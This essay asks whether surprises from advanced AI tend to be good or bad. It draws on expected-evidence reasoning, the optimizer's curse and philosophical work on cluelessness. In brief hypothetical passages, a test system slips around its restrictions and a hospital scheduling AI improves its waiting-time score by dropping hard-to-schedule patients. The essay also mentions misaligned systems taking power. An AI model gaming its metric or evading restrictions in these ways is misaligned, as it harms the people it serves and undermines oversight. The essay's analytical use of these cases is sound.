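# Whether surprises from advanced AI have a predictable direction, good or bad

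## What counts as a surprise, and what it means for surprises to have a direction

Forecasts about advanced AI (systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work) cover when it will arrive, what it will be able to do, and whether it will leave people better or worse off. Few forecasters expect to be right about all of this. Some think the surprises will mostly do harm, others think they will mostly be welcome, and others think nobody can know their direction in advance.

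In a 2023 exchange, two people agreed that errors were certain but disagreed about whether they were a reason for hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks that advanced AI will almost certainly end humanity, said on the podcast *Bankless* that he had to be wrong about something but took no comfort from it. He argued that people who build their first rocket will get something wrong, but it would be surprising if their mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, replied in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that someone who has many arguments for catastrophe and learns that one of them fails should on average become more hopeful. Pope compared Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who says the rocket project is doomed, rather than an engineer who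 says the rocket will fly, so mistakes in his reasoning would make success more likely.

Pope accepted the remark if Yudkowsky meant it for optimists, so they disagree partly about whose forecast contains the error. When a forecast rests on a false assumption, things will usually go worse than an optimist predicted or better than a pessimist predicted. We therefore need to specify which forecast the surprises would contradict before we can say whether they will be good or bad.

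A *surprise* is an outcome that a stated forecast gave a low probability or did not list. The probability is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Pope's credence in doom, for example, was about 0.05. The same event can surprise one forecaster and not another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. If "low" means below 10 percent, such rapid progress would surprise the median superforecaster but not the median expert.

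The *baseline* is the forecast or state of affairs against which we judge a surprise to be good or bad. Suppose a forecaster expects AI-designed drugs to halve cancer deaths by 2035, and gives only a 3 percent chance that deaths will fall by a tenth or less. If deaths then fall by a tenth, the result is much worse than she forecast but still a large improvement on today's death rate. Both judgments are correct, so two people who use different baselines can disagree about whether the surprise is good or bad while agreeing on all the facts.

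### Outcomes on the list and outcomes off it

The definition covers two different kinds of outcome, those the forecaster considered and thought unlikely and those that never occurred to her. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) uses roulette to distinguish them. American wheels have a pocket marked 00, and European wheels don't. One player knows both games and wrongly believes that the wheel in front of her is European, so she has thought of 00 and ruled it out. (Europeans once did the same with black swans, which were a stock example of the impossible until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.) Another player has never heard of the American game, so 00 has not occurred to him. Both are surprised when the ball lands there, but the first player could have avoided her mistake by checking the wheel,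 while the second had no reason to check.

He knows of 37 pockets and gives each a credence of 1/37, which leaves no probability for 00, whose real chance is 1/38, or about 2.6 percent. The usual repair is a *catch-all*, an "anything else" entry that holds the probability of everything unlisted. Deciding how large to make it is hard, and forecasters have several methods. But even a catch-all of exactly the right size would not tell him whether "anything else" wins or loses his bet. 00 loses every bet on red or black, so the gap in his list has a direction, against him, and he can't tell this from what he knows.

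An *unknown unknown* is a possibility that the forecaster has not thought of. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase famous in 2002. Faulkner and colleagues use it more strictly, for a question that a person does not realise she has failed to answer. If she has asked a question but missed an answer, they call the missing answer an "unimagined possibility". Forecasts of AI can miss both kinds, and the looser definition includes both.

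A forecaster can also be surprised when all the possible outcomes are known, which matters for AI because so much of the debate concerns a yes-or-no question. Faulkner and colleagues use the example of a possible European war. War either comes or it doesn't, so the list of outcomes is complete and needs no catch-all, but a forecaster may have no idea of the influences that will make war more or less likely. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is the same kind of question. Anyone can imagine both answers and still fail to imagine the invention, treaty or accident that determines which one comes true.

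People often confuse these ideas with the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Law & Liberty, an online magazine, equates uncertainty in the older economists' sense with an unknown unknown. For Knight, a person faces risk when she knows, by calculation or from past statistics, how often each result occurs in a group of similar cases. She faces uncertainty when the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. John Maynard Keynes held a similar view, and one of his examples was the price of copper in twenty years. As Faulkner and colleagues observe, everyone can imagine the possible prices, but people lack a sound way to assign them probabilities. Some Bayesians, who treat every probability as a degree of belief, reply that a rational person always has such probabilities, so Knight's distinction disappears.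 Even if they are right, a person can assign a probability to an outcome she has never conceived of only through a catch-all category for everything she hasn't thought of. Knight did mention such outcomes in a single sentence, on "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected" that one could hardly call them errors of judgment.

He also noticed that in ordinary speech people talk of the "risk" of a loss and the "uncertainty" of a gain. The choice of word suggests a bad or good direction before anyone has argued for one.

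### Three questions about direction

Someone who claims that AI surprises tend to be bad might be answering any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Does the surprise raise or lower the forecast chance of catastrophe? Imagine that a system under test finds a way around its restrictions and the testers stop it at once. Nobody is worse off, yet a forecaster may reasonably raise her credence in a later disaster. It can go the other way. An accident that costs lives might push governments into controls that make a much larger accident less likely. (Under a rule called conservation of expected evidence, a consistent forecaster cannot expect her credence to drift one way on average. The rule does not stop her from expecting the future to be worse than the present.)

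One way to judge the direction of a surprise is by whether the outcome is good or bad for people. The natural baseline is life as it is now, or as it would have been without the surprise. The direction can differ from a person's general mood about AI. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in catastrophe is very pessimistic, but if she turns out to be wrong, the surprise will be a good one.

We can't tell by counting cases whether the bad surprises are larger than the good ones, because that depends on how much is gained or lost in each. Each row of the table below has ten equally likely surprises, with gains and losses measured against the same baseline.

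| Ten equally likely surprises | Share that are good | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine gains of 1, one loss of 5 | 90% | +4 | +0.4 |
| Nine gains of 1, one loss of 20 | 90% | −11 | −1.1 |
| Nine losses of 1, one gain of 20 | 10% | +11 | +1.1 |

In the middle row, nine in ten surprises are good but the average surprise does harm, so an optimist and a pessimist can each cite a true fact. If a share *p* of surprises are good, with an average gain of *g*, and the rest are bad, with an average loss of *L*, then the average surprise is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is negative whenever *L*/*g* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When 90 percent of surprises are good, the average loss has to be more than nine times the average gain for the average surprise to do harm, and when 99 percent are good, it has to be more than 99 times the average gain.

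Experience is a poor guide to the kind of surprise in the middle row. Someone who experiences five independent surprises of this kind has a 59 percent chance of seeing only good ones, and might well conclude that surprises are nothing to fear. The calculations also assume that gains and losses can be measured on one scale. That is easy enough for money, but very hard when comparing a cheaper medicine with the death of everyone.

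### Why an unexpected action need not be a harmful one

Much of the worry about AI surprises concerns *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person wants to do harm and the system may accurately follow their wishes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an unexpected action is not always a sign of misalignment, because an unexpected strategy can still lead to an acceptable outcome. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to shorten its waiting times. The system might find an ordering of appointments that no manager had considered, or it might drop the patients who are hardest to schedule. Both strategies would surprise the staff and improve the measured waiting time, but only the first does what the hospital wanted. People can also foresee an action perfectly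 and still be harmed by it. And they can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, as when a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster and expects to lose.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give a condition under which strange behaviour would be harmless. Let *S* be the score that a system maximises and *H* the value of its behaviour by the standard people actually care about, both on the same scale. Suppose that for every available strategy the two differ by at most ε. Call the strategy with the highest score *s*, and the one that people would have chosen *h*. Then

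*H*(*h*) ≤ *S*(*h*) + ε ≤ *S*(*s*) + ε ≤ *H*(*s*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because *s* has the highest score. So the system's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available one, however odd it looks. If ε is small, the choice is close to the best even if nobody foresaw the strategy.

The bound assumes that the error is small for every strategy, but developers can compare *S* and *H* only on cases they have examined. The error may be much larger for the strategies that a powerful search finds. The bound also does not cover any severe harm that the standard *H* leaves out. Whether unexpected strategies are dangerous therefore depends on how accurate the score *S* is in cases nobody has checked. The fact that a strategy was unexpected is not enough to determine this.

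### Why faster progress has no sign of its own

A sudden gain in capability is another surprise that people label too quickly. Whether it is good or bad depends on who uses it, for what, and what stands in the way. A system that finds software flaws twice as fast, for example, will help a company repair its code and also help a thief break into it. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about AI systems that speed up AI research. The net effect of faster progress "cannot be assumed in advance", because it could leave safeguards behind or improve the tools for testing and defence. In their account, the danger depends on capability relative to the means of controlling it. A widening gap between the two need not be dangerous if the existing safeguards have margin to spare, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

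There is plenty of room for surprises about pace. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, set out four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed:

- Progress stalls. Systems quickly do jobs that take a person hours, but they remain unreliable and need a good deal of human help.
- Progress slows. Systems become useful assistants that can hold a longer task together, though they still lack a robust ability to learn new skills.
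- Progress continues. Systems complete many professional jobs on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates. Systems match or surpass people across cognitive tasks and work towards broad goals on their own.

The authors regard all four as plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. A steady overall trend also doesn't rule out sudden changes in particular skills. For example, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, although researchers dispute how unpredictable such jumps are.

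A forecaster who is nearly certain of one of these scenarios should be ready for a surprise, but she can't tell from the width of the range whether it will be good or bad. A stall, for example, would disappoint people waiting for new medicines and relieve people who fear losing control of the systems.

The four scenarios cover the possible speeds fairly well. Pace, like the price of copper, varies along a single scale, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about it without having failed to imagine the outcome. The technology's uses don't fall on such a scale. Faulkner and colleagues expect unimagined possibilities to be most common where a question is open-ended, the system is complex and the horizon is long, and one of their examples is the products that a major scientific advance might lead to in ten years. A forecast of AI can therefore include nearly every possible speed and still miss a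 great many of the consequences, which are what make a surprise good or bad.

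## Why a consistent forecaster cannot expect to be surprised in one direction

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent but expects to put it at 20 percent after another year of news. If she trusts next year's judgment, she should say 20 percent now. This follows from a general rule called *conservation of expected evidence*, which says that her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold after new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

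It follows from a basic fact about probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that AI causes a catastrophe, and *E* a piece of news that may or may not arrive. If *H* is true, either the news arrives or it doesn't, so the probability of *H* splits into two parts:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* and *E*) + *P*(*H* and not *E*).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the one, times the chance of the other given the first. So

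*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*)*P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*)*P*(not *E*),

where *P*(*H* | *E*) means the probability of *H* given *E*. The left side is her credence today. The right side is the average of the two credences she could hold once she knows whether *E* happened, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a bad outcome at 10 percent, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance of reassuring news that would lower her estimate to 5. Her current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of her possible later ones, so if alarming news would raise it to *x* percent, then 10 = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × *x*, and *x* is 55. The reassuring news would lower her estimate by 5 points and the alarming news would raise it by 45, so the expected change is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 45 = 0. She can be 90 percent sure which way her estimate will move and still expect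 no change on average. If she thought the alarming news would raise it only to 30, the average would be 7.5, and her current estimate of 10 percent would be too high by her own reckoning.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a bad outcome at 90 percent and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that bad news will raise his estimate to 95 percent. In the remaining cases, his estimate must fall to 45 percent for the average to stay at 90. He should therefore expect bad news to raise his estimate slightly most of the time, and good news to lower it sharply on rare occasions.

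In both cases the large surprise goes against what the person already believes, partly because a credence of 10 percent can fall by at most 10 points but can rise by as much as 90. So an optimist who says her biggest surprises would be bad is mostly describing her own initial expectations. The same is true of the engineers in Yudkowsky's rocket analogy, who began by expecting the rocket to fly.

### How much more worried one can expect to become

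The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that many people, himself included, became much more worried whenever a better model came out. That makes sense for someone who didn't expect better models, but Carlsmith had expected them, and he suspected that some of his alarm was a response to things he already knew.

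He says the chance that a consistent person's credence will ever grow *k*-fold is at most 1/*k*. Someone whose credence is 1 percent should therefore expect at most a 50 percent chance of ever reaching 2 percent, and at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10 percent.

To see why, let *p* be her credence today and *q* the chance that it ever reaches *kp*. Suppose she writes down her credence when it first reaches *kp*, or at the end if it never does. The rule holds at every step, so stopping at *kp* does not change the average, and the number she writes down must average *p*. That number is at least *kp* with probability *q* and at least zero otherwise, so *p* ≥ *q* × *kp*, which means *q* ≤ 1/*k*.

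There is no matching limit on how likely a large fall is. The forecaster above, whose credence was 10 percent, was 90 percent likely to halve it. But a pessimist can apply the limit on rises to the probability of survival. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe gives survival a probability of 0.01 percent, and should think there is at most a 1 percent chance that he will ever raise it to 1 percent.

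The bound is strictest for people with extreme views. Carlsmith takes the figure of 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, from David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the risk. Anyone who gives the risk that probability should be at least 99.99 percent sure that their estimate will never reach 0.2 percent. If they also think that the next model will probably be impressive, and that seeing an impressive model would raise their estimate to 1 percent, their beliefs are inconsistent, and they can discover this before the model exists.

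Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own figures. In 2021 he gave a 5 percent chance to catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by then. If the catastrophe requires such systems, these figures imply about an 8 percent chance of it once they exist. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened when he faced such systems than an 8 percent chance would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have thought less than 50 percent likely. He says he was wrong, and advises others in his position to admit it rather than hold down their new estimate to look consistent.

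### When growing worry is reasonable

A consistent forecaster can sometimes predict which way her beliefs will move, as the first example showed, although people sometimes shorten the rule to say that she can't. Carlsmith thinks that in most situations a person should expect to grow more confident of whatever she already believes. A sceptic about AI risk should then expect to become less worried over the years, and steadily rising worry would be a sign that something is wrong. But he also describes cases, suggested to him by the researcher Katja Grace, in which a sane person should expect to become more worried about something she thinks will probably never happen.

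In one example, you are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign and your credence will rise to 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance that you will see the sign and your credence will drop to zero.

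A view about AI can have the same structure. Someone may think that advanced AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of killing everyone, and that little evidence about this risk will appear beforehand. Each year that progress continues removes one of her reasons for comfort, so she should expect her worry to rise until the systems arrive and then fall if they prove safe. But if she expects to learn early on how dangerous the systems are, she should probably expect reassurance instead.

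The rise also has to be small. The estimate of the passenger in the boat goes up by 2 points. If she doesn't see the sign and her estimate jumps to 50 percent, either she has seen something she did not expect or 8 percent was never her real estimate.

The forecast probability that an event will happen by a deadline usually falls as time passes without the event. Suppose each of the next 25 years has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. The chance of a catastrophe by the end of the period is 22.2 percent, and after one quiet year it falls to 21.4 percent. The forecaster can be 99 percent sure that she will lower her estimate next year, but she can't lower it in advance, because the 1 percent chance that it will jump to 100 percent offsets the likely drop.

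| Case | Credence now | Likely news | Unlikely news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 90% chance: falls to 5% | 10% chance: rises to 55% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% chance: rises to 95% | 10% chance: falls to 45% |
| Boat on the river | 8% | 80% chance: rises to 10% | 20% chance: falls to 0% |
| Catastrophe within 25 years | 22.2% | 99% chance: falls to 21.4% | 1% chance: rises to 100% |

### Whether to "just update all the way"

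*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a consistent person's credence in an AI catastrophe may rightly creep upwards for years. Suppose you believe that either AI will end in disaster or somebody, at some unpredictable moment, will solve alignment first. Your credence in disaster should rise slightly with every month that passes without a solution, and fall sharply if a convincing one appears. The small chance of a large drop balances the likely small increases. Critics sometimes tell people whose credence keeps rising to jump straight to where the trend is heading, but doing so would ignore the chance of that drop.

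The critics are sometimes right. If a person's only reason for calm is one specific obstacle to dangerous AI, and she learns that the obstacle doesn't exist, she should revise her forecast fully at once rather than gradually.

A commenter on the post points out a third possibility, in which the person should lower their estimate. For example, you might start at 1 percent and double the odds each time a colleague announces that they have come to believe in the danger. After five announcements you are at 24 percent, and after ten you would be at 91. But if the same report persuaded all of them, and it justifies only one doubling, then at 24 percent you should go back down to about 2 percent, not extrapolate the trend upward.

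Yudkowsky has described learning about a subject and realising afterwards that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* examines whether this breaks the rule. It would if he had known this beforehand and not changed his view. But he says he saw it in retrospect, so he is reporting a mistake in his earlier credence, much like the one Carlsmith found in his own. His remark does not justify expecting such a drift in future. Anyone who thinks that nearly every fact about AI will make her more pessimistic should either become more pessimistic now or name the rare fact that would make her much more hopeful.

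So an outsider who doesn't know the model behind a person's trend can learn little from its shape about whether she is being reasonable, though some patterns are informative. At each step a consistent forecaster's expected change is zero, so the expected square of her credence grows by the expected square of the change. If she starts at credence *p* and eventually learns the answer, her final credence is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its square averages *p*. Her squared changes therefore add up, on average, to *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

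A consistent forecaster at 10 percent should expect the squares of all her future changes to add up to 0.09. A change of one percentage point adds only 0.0001, so she could make one every week for 17 years before reaching that total. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* likewise argues that one-point changes in most weeks can be rational for someone who keeps learning about AI, though it advises against aiming for them. Large swings are much harder to justify. By Carlsmith's bound, the chance of going from 20 percent to 30 is at most 2/3, and the chance of then returning to 20 is at most 7/8. The probability of ten such round trips is therefore below half a percent. Even an observer who knows nothing about AI can tell that a forecaster who makes them is almost certainly overreacting to something.

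Forecasters who update too slowly are harder to identify, because a single steady climb in a forecast could also come from a run of evidence pointing the same way. With many settled questions, an observer can check whether the events to which a forecaster gave 80 percent happened about 80 percent of the time, and whether her later revisions were repeatedly too small. Published AI forecasts can be tested the same way.

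### What the rule leaves open

The rule constrains how a person expects her own forecast to change, but it doesn't make the forecast right. Suppose Ana puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, Ben puts it at 50, and both are waiting for the result of a safety test. They agree that the result will be bad with 80 percent probability if catastrophe is coming and 20 percent if it isn't. A bad result would raise Ana's estimate to 31 percent, and a good one would lower it to 3. She thinks a bad result is 26 percent likely, so she expects her estimate after the test to average 10 percent, as the rule requires. Ben thinks a bad result is 50 percent likely, so he expects Ana's estimate to rise to about 17 percent on average. She expects his to fall from 50 to about 36.

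Ana and Ben each expect the other to be surprised in a predictable direction, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Conservation of expected evidence therefore cannot settle whether AI surprises tend to be bad. Under that rule, Ben can expect outcomes to be worse than Ana's forecast, but not worse than his own.

The rule also helps less with possibilities that nobody has listed. *Update more slowly* warns that a person who shifts weight between several hypotheses is assuming that the correct one is among them. The equation itself can't fail, because "*E*" and "not *E*" cover everything. But "not *E*" includes developments the forecaster has never imagined, and she has to say how likely a catastrophe would be if one of them occurred.

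If a forecaster leaves out the possibilities she hasn't listed, her credence can drift even though she handles every listed one correctly. Suppose she adds up five separate routes to catastrophe at 2 percentage points each, then thinks of a new one every year. Her total climbs from 10 to 20 percent in five years. A colleague who began with the dangers and keeps discovering safeguards would drift downwards. An outsider who saw how the two lists were growing could predict both trends.

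The credence a person will actually hold can also differ from the one the evidence would justify. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, *Reflection*, that one's credence in any claim should equal one's expected future credence in it. Critics answered with cases that, as van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges, mostly resembled that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgment. Spohn (2023) adds more ordinary reasons to distrust a future self, who may be tired, forgetful or prejudiced.

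*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses a drug that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take it tomorrow, you can predict that you will be almost sure you can fly, but this gives you no evidence that you can. Briggs therefore requires Reflection only of someone who is certain that she will learn true things and respond to them correctly. Everyone else should subtract the bias they expect. If you learn that your later credence will be *r*, and you expect it to exceed what your evidence supports by *D*, your credence now should be *r* − *D*.

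In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90 percent sure that a magician knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely either way. If he says heads, you ought to be 95 percent sure he is right, because he has a 90 percent chance of knowing and a 5 percent chance of not knowing but guessing right. You will be 100 percent sure, so *D* is 5 points.

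A forecaster who expects some future AI system to frighten her has to make the same kind of correction. Carlsmith compares her to a person with a fear of flying, who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she boards and rightly ignores this while planning the trip. In the case of AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen the systems up close. He calls this a judgment call, and it is hard because the fear could come from new information or from nerves.

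### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

A person can also be predictably disappointed even if none of her individual estimates is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed how this happens when someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

Suppose a government is choosing between two AI safety programmes, each of which would really prevent 10 accidents. Its analysts' estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are unbiased, since they average 10, and the two errors are independent. There are four equally likely results:

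| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for the chosen programme | Accidents really prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The estimate for the chosen programme averages 11, so the government should expect the result to fall short of it by one accident on average. It will be disappointed three times in four. This happens even though the analysts did nothing wrong with either programme, because the government is more likely to choose a programme when its estimate happens to be too high.

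Expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options it is about two. It shrinks when one option is much better than the rest, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced the mistake to their simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. Picking the highest estimate still finds the best option 73 percent of the time in that case, so the choice can be sound even when its forecast is too optimistic.

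A forecaster can correct for this by adjusting each estimate towards what such options are usually worth, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". If safety programmes typically prevent 10 accidents, and the true number varies between programmes about as much as the estimates vary through error, an estimate of 14 should come down to 12. If the forecaster adjusts her estimates in this way, and has a correct view of what programmes are usually worth, she should expect no disappointment on average, even from the programme she ranks highest. Conservation of expected evidence again requires the correction, because she knew before announcing the result that the highest unadjusted estimate would probably be too high.

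The curse gives surprises a direction that depends on what people were selecting for. If a government picks the one of 30 possible AI disasters that looks most damaging, and takes the raw estimates at face value, the same arithmetic makes that disaster likely to be milder than predicted.

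## Whether good and bad unknowns cancel out when nobody can foresee them

The symmetry argument is the simplest case for thinking that surprises from AI have no predictable direction. According to this argument, a forecaster who has no idea which consequences she has missed has no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, so she can count them as zero and decide using the ones she knows.

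Suppose a government is choosing between a licensing scheme for powerful AI systems (A) and no scheme (B). Let *K* be the expected value of the consequences its analysts have listed, and *U* the expected value of those they haven't. A beats B by

[*K*(A) − *K*(B)] + [*U*(A) − *U*(B)].

According to the symmetry argument, *U*(A) − *U*(B) is zero. Unlisted events that would happen with or without the scheme, however terrible, add the same amount to *U*(A) and *U*(B), so they drop out of the difference. Unlisted events that depend on the scheme cancel out if every surprise that would favour it has an equally likely and equally large counterpart that would count against it.

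Even if good and bad surprises cancel out in expectation, they can still be huge. A bet of a million pounds on a fair coin has an expected value of zero, but it is still risky. So a person can accept the symmetry argument and still think that AI may turn out far better or far worse than anyone has forecast.

### Where the symmetry comes from

The argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, which says that a person with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal credence. But her credence in an outcome then depends on how she divides up the possibilities, even if she learns nothing new about AI. If she sorts AI surprises into those that harm everyone and those that don't, "harms everyone" gets 1/2. If she sorts them into harmful for everyone, good for everyone and mixed, it gets 1/3. If she also splits the mixed ones in two by who gains, it gets 1/4.

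In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that ignorance of this sort is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their results. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Much smaller acts can also change who will exist. A couple who go to bed an hour later will probably conceive a different child, and the difference spreads through every later generation. Foreseeable effects are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman considered the reply that the unforeseeable effects cancel out, but he did not accept it because it relies on the principle of indifference, which he did not fully trust.

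Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, defended the principle for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an elderly man across the road may delay a driver and so, centuries later, produce a tyrant, but as far as anyone can tell, walking past him is just as likely to produce one. Greaves thinks it reasonable to let these possibilities cancel, and calls such cases simple cluelessness. In a case of complex cluelessness, a person has real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour each option, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that protects children from malaria may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them.

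Choosing the font for a laboratory's safety report is a simple case, while deciding whether to pause AI development is a complex one. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni lists reasons for and against a pause. It could give researchers time to solve alignment and institutions time to prepare. It could also come too early, when AI systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. Unused computing power might pile up during the pause, and the most careful developers would be the most likely to comply. We know a good deal about how a pause could help or hurt, but these reasons don't form matching pairs that would cancel out. Almost every AI policy that people argue about is complex in the same way.

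### What one discovery does to the balance

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the symmetry between good and bad unknowns fails as soon as a person discovers something new. By "unawareness" he means both possibilities nobody has thought of and those people have thought of only in outline.

His example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have feelings. A campaigner begins by assuming that the considerations she has missed balance out. Then she learns that her campaign could help misaligned systems take power by winning them human sympathy. Besides being a new consideration, this is evidence about the ones she is still missing, since a person who has overlooked one danger may have overlooked others. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely she was to come across a danger anyway,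 given what she reads, whom she talks to and what she finds interesting.

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose she first thought it equally likely that the undiscovered considerations are mostly dangers or mostly benefits.

| What she tends to notice | Chance her next find is a danger, if most are dangers | Same chance, if most are benefits | Credence in "mostly dangers" after finding one danger | After finding one danger and one benefit |
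|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Dangers | 90% | 80% | 53% | 36% |
| Benefits | 20% | 10% | 67% | 64% |

If she notices dangers and benefits equally, finding one of each brings her back to 50 percent. If she tends to notice dangers, finding a benefit is stronger evidence than finding a danger, so she ends up leaning towards benefits. She doesn't know which row describes her. DiGiovanni thinks that real people are in this position with a great many considerations, and that they have no grounds for saying the good and bad ones balance exactly. In his view, the sign of the total is indeterminate, which doesn't mean that the total is zero.

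By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster can value the unknowns at zero today and still expect her next discovery to change that value, as long as the possible changes average zero. So the claim that a discovery will break the symmetry between good and bad unknowns doesn't by itself show that it is a mistake to assume symmetry now. DiGiovanni's case therefore has to depend on what people have already found, through a search whose bias they cannot measure.

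A commenter on DiGiovanni's later summary replied that if new considerations reveal a bias, people should correct for it and act on the better estimate. That is right for anyone who knows which row of the table they are in. DiGiovanni argues that people don't know this, so he and the commenter disagree about whether they must settle on a number anyway.

### Using a range instead of a number

She could pick one, perhaps by averaging the rows. DiGiovanni thinks any single number would be arbitrary. He prefers *imprecise credences*, in which a person's belief is a range of probabilities.

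Suppose the licensing scheme's unlisted consequences will be worth either +10 or −10 compared with no scheme. If the government's credence that they will be good is exactly 0.5, their expected value is zero. If its credence is the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value runs from 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4. The table adds a known benefit in both cases.

| Known benefit of the scheme | Total if the credence is exactly 0.5 | Total if the credence is 0.4 to 0.7 |
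|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 to +4 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 to +5 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 to +7 |

If the unknowns are worth exactly zero, a known benefit of 1 is enough to decide in favor of the scheme. If they could be worth anything from −2 to +4, the government needs a known benefit of more than 2 for the scheme to come out ahead throughout the range. A small bonus can therefore test whether you consider two options equal. If you would still be unsure which to choose after the bonus was added to one of them, you didn't consider them equal to begin with.

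The calculation uses the *maximality rule*, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this rule seems to conflict with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.

DiGiovanni applies a similar rule to research on AI control, which aims to let developers use a system safely even if it is misaligned. He estimates that the research might lower the chance that rogue AI systems permanently impose their values by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1, since companies with good controls could become complacent. It might also raise the chance of a lasting future under benevolent people by 1 point, or lower it by half a point. The category "every other possibility" has the widest range, from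 −2.1 to +2.6 points, because it must offset the other changes so that the total is zero.

He says that he made these numbers up and that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. But any range that includes both harm and benefit will give an unclear answer, whatever the subject, so the example illustrates his view but gives it little support. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, whom he quotes, think that any reasonable range is much narrower. They doubt that it would include any probability at which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

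### The 2026 essay competition

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, reduced the argument to three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to add up every consequence for everyone, would give it the higher expected value.
- If your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason.
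- For any two actions, your picture is that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. People may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns effects on all sentient beings for all time. He accepts that people can trust their judgment on a smaller scale, where they understand what drives the results and have succeeded at similar tasks before. Much of his case rests on space colonisation and contact with alien civilisations, which have little bearing on whether AI will raise unemployment in the next five years. Whether AI will kill everyone this century falls between these two scales. A forecaster can ignore alien civilisations when considering that question, but nobody has experience of controlling systems much more capable than people.

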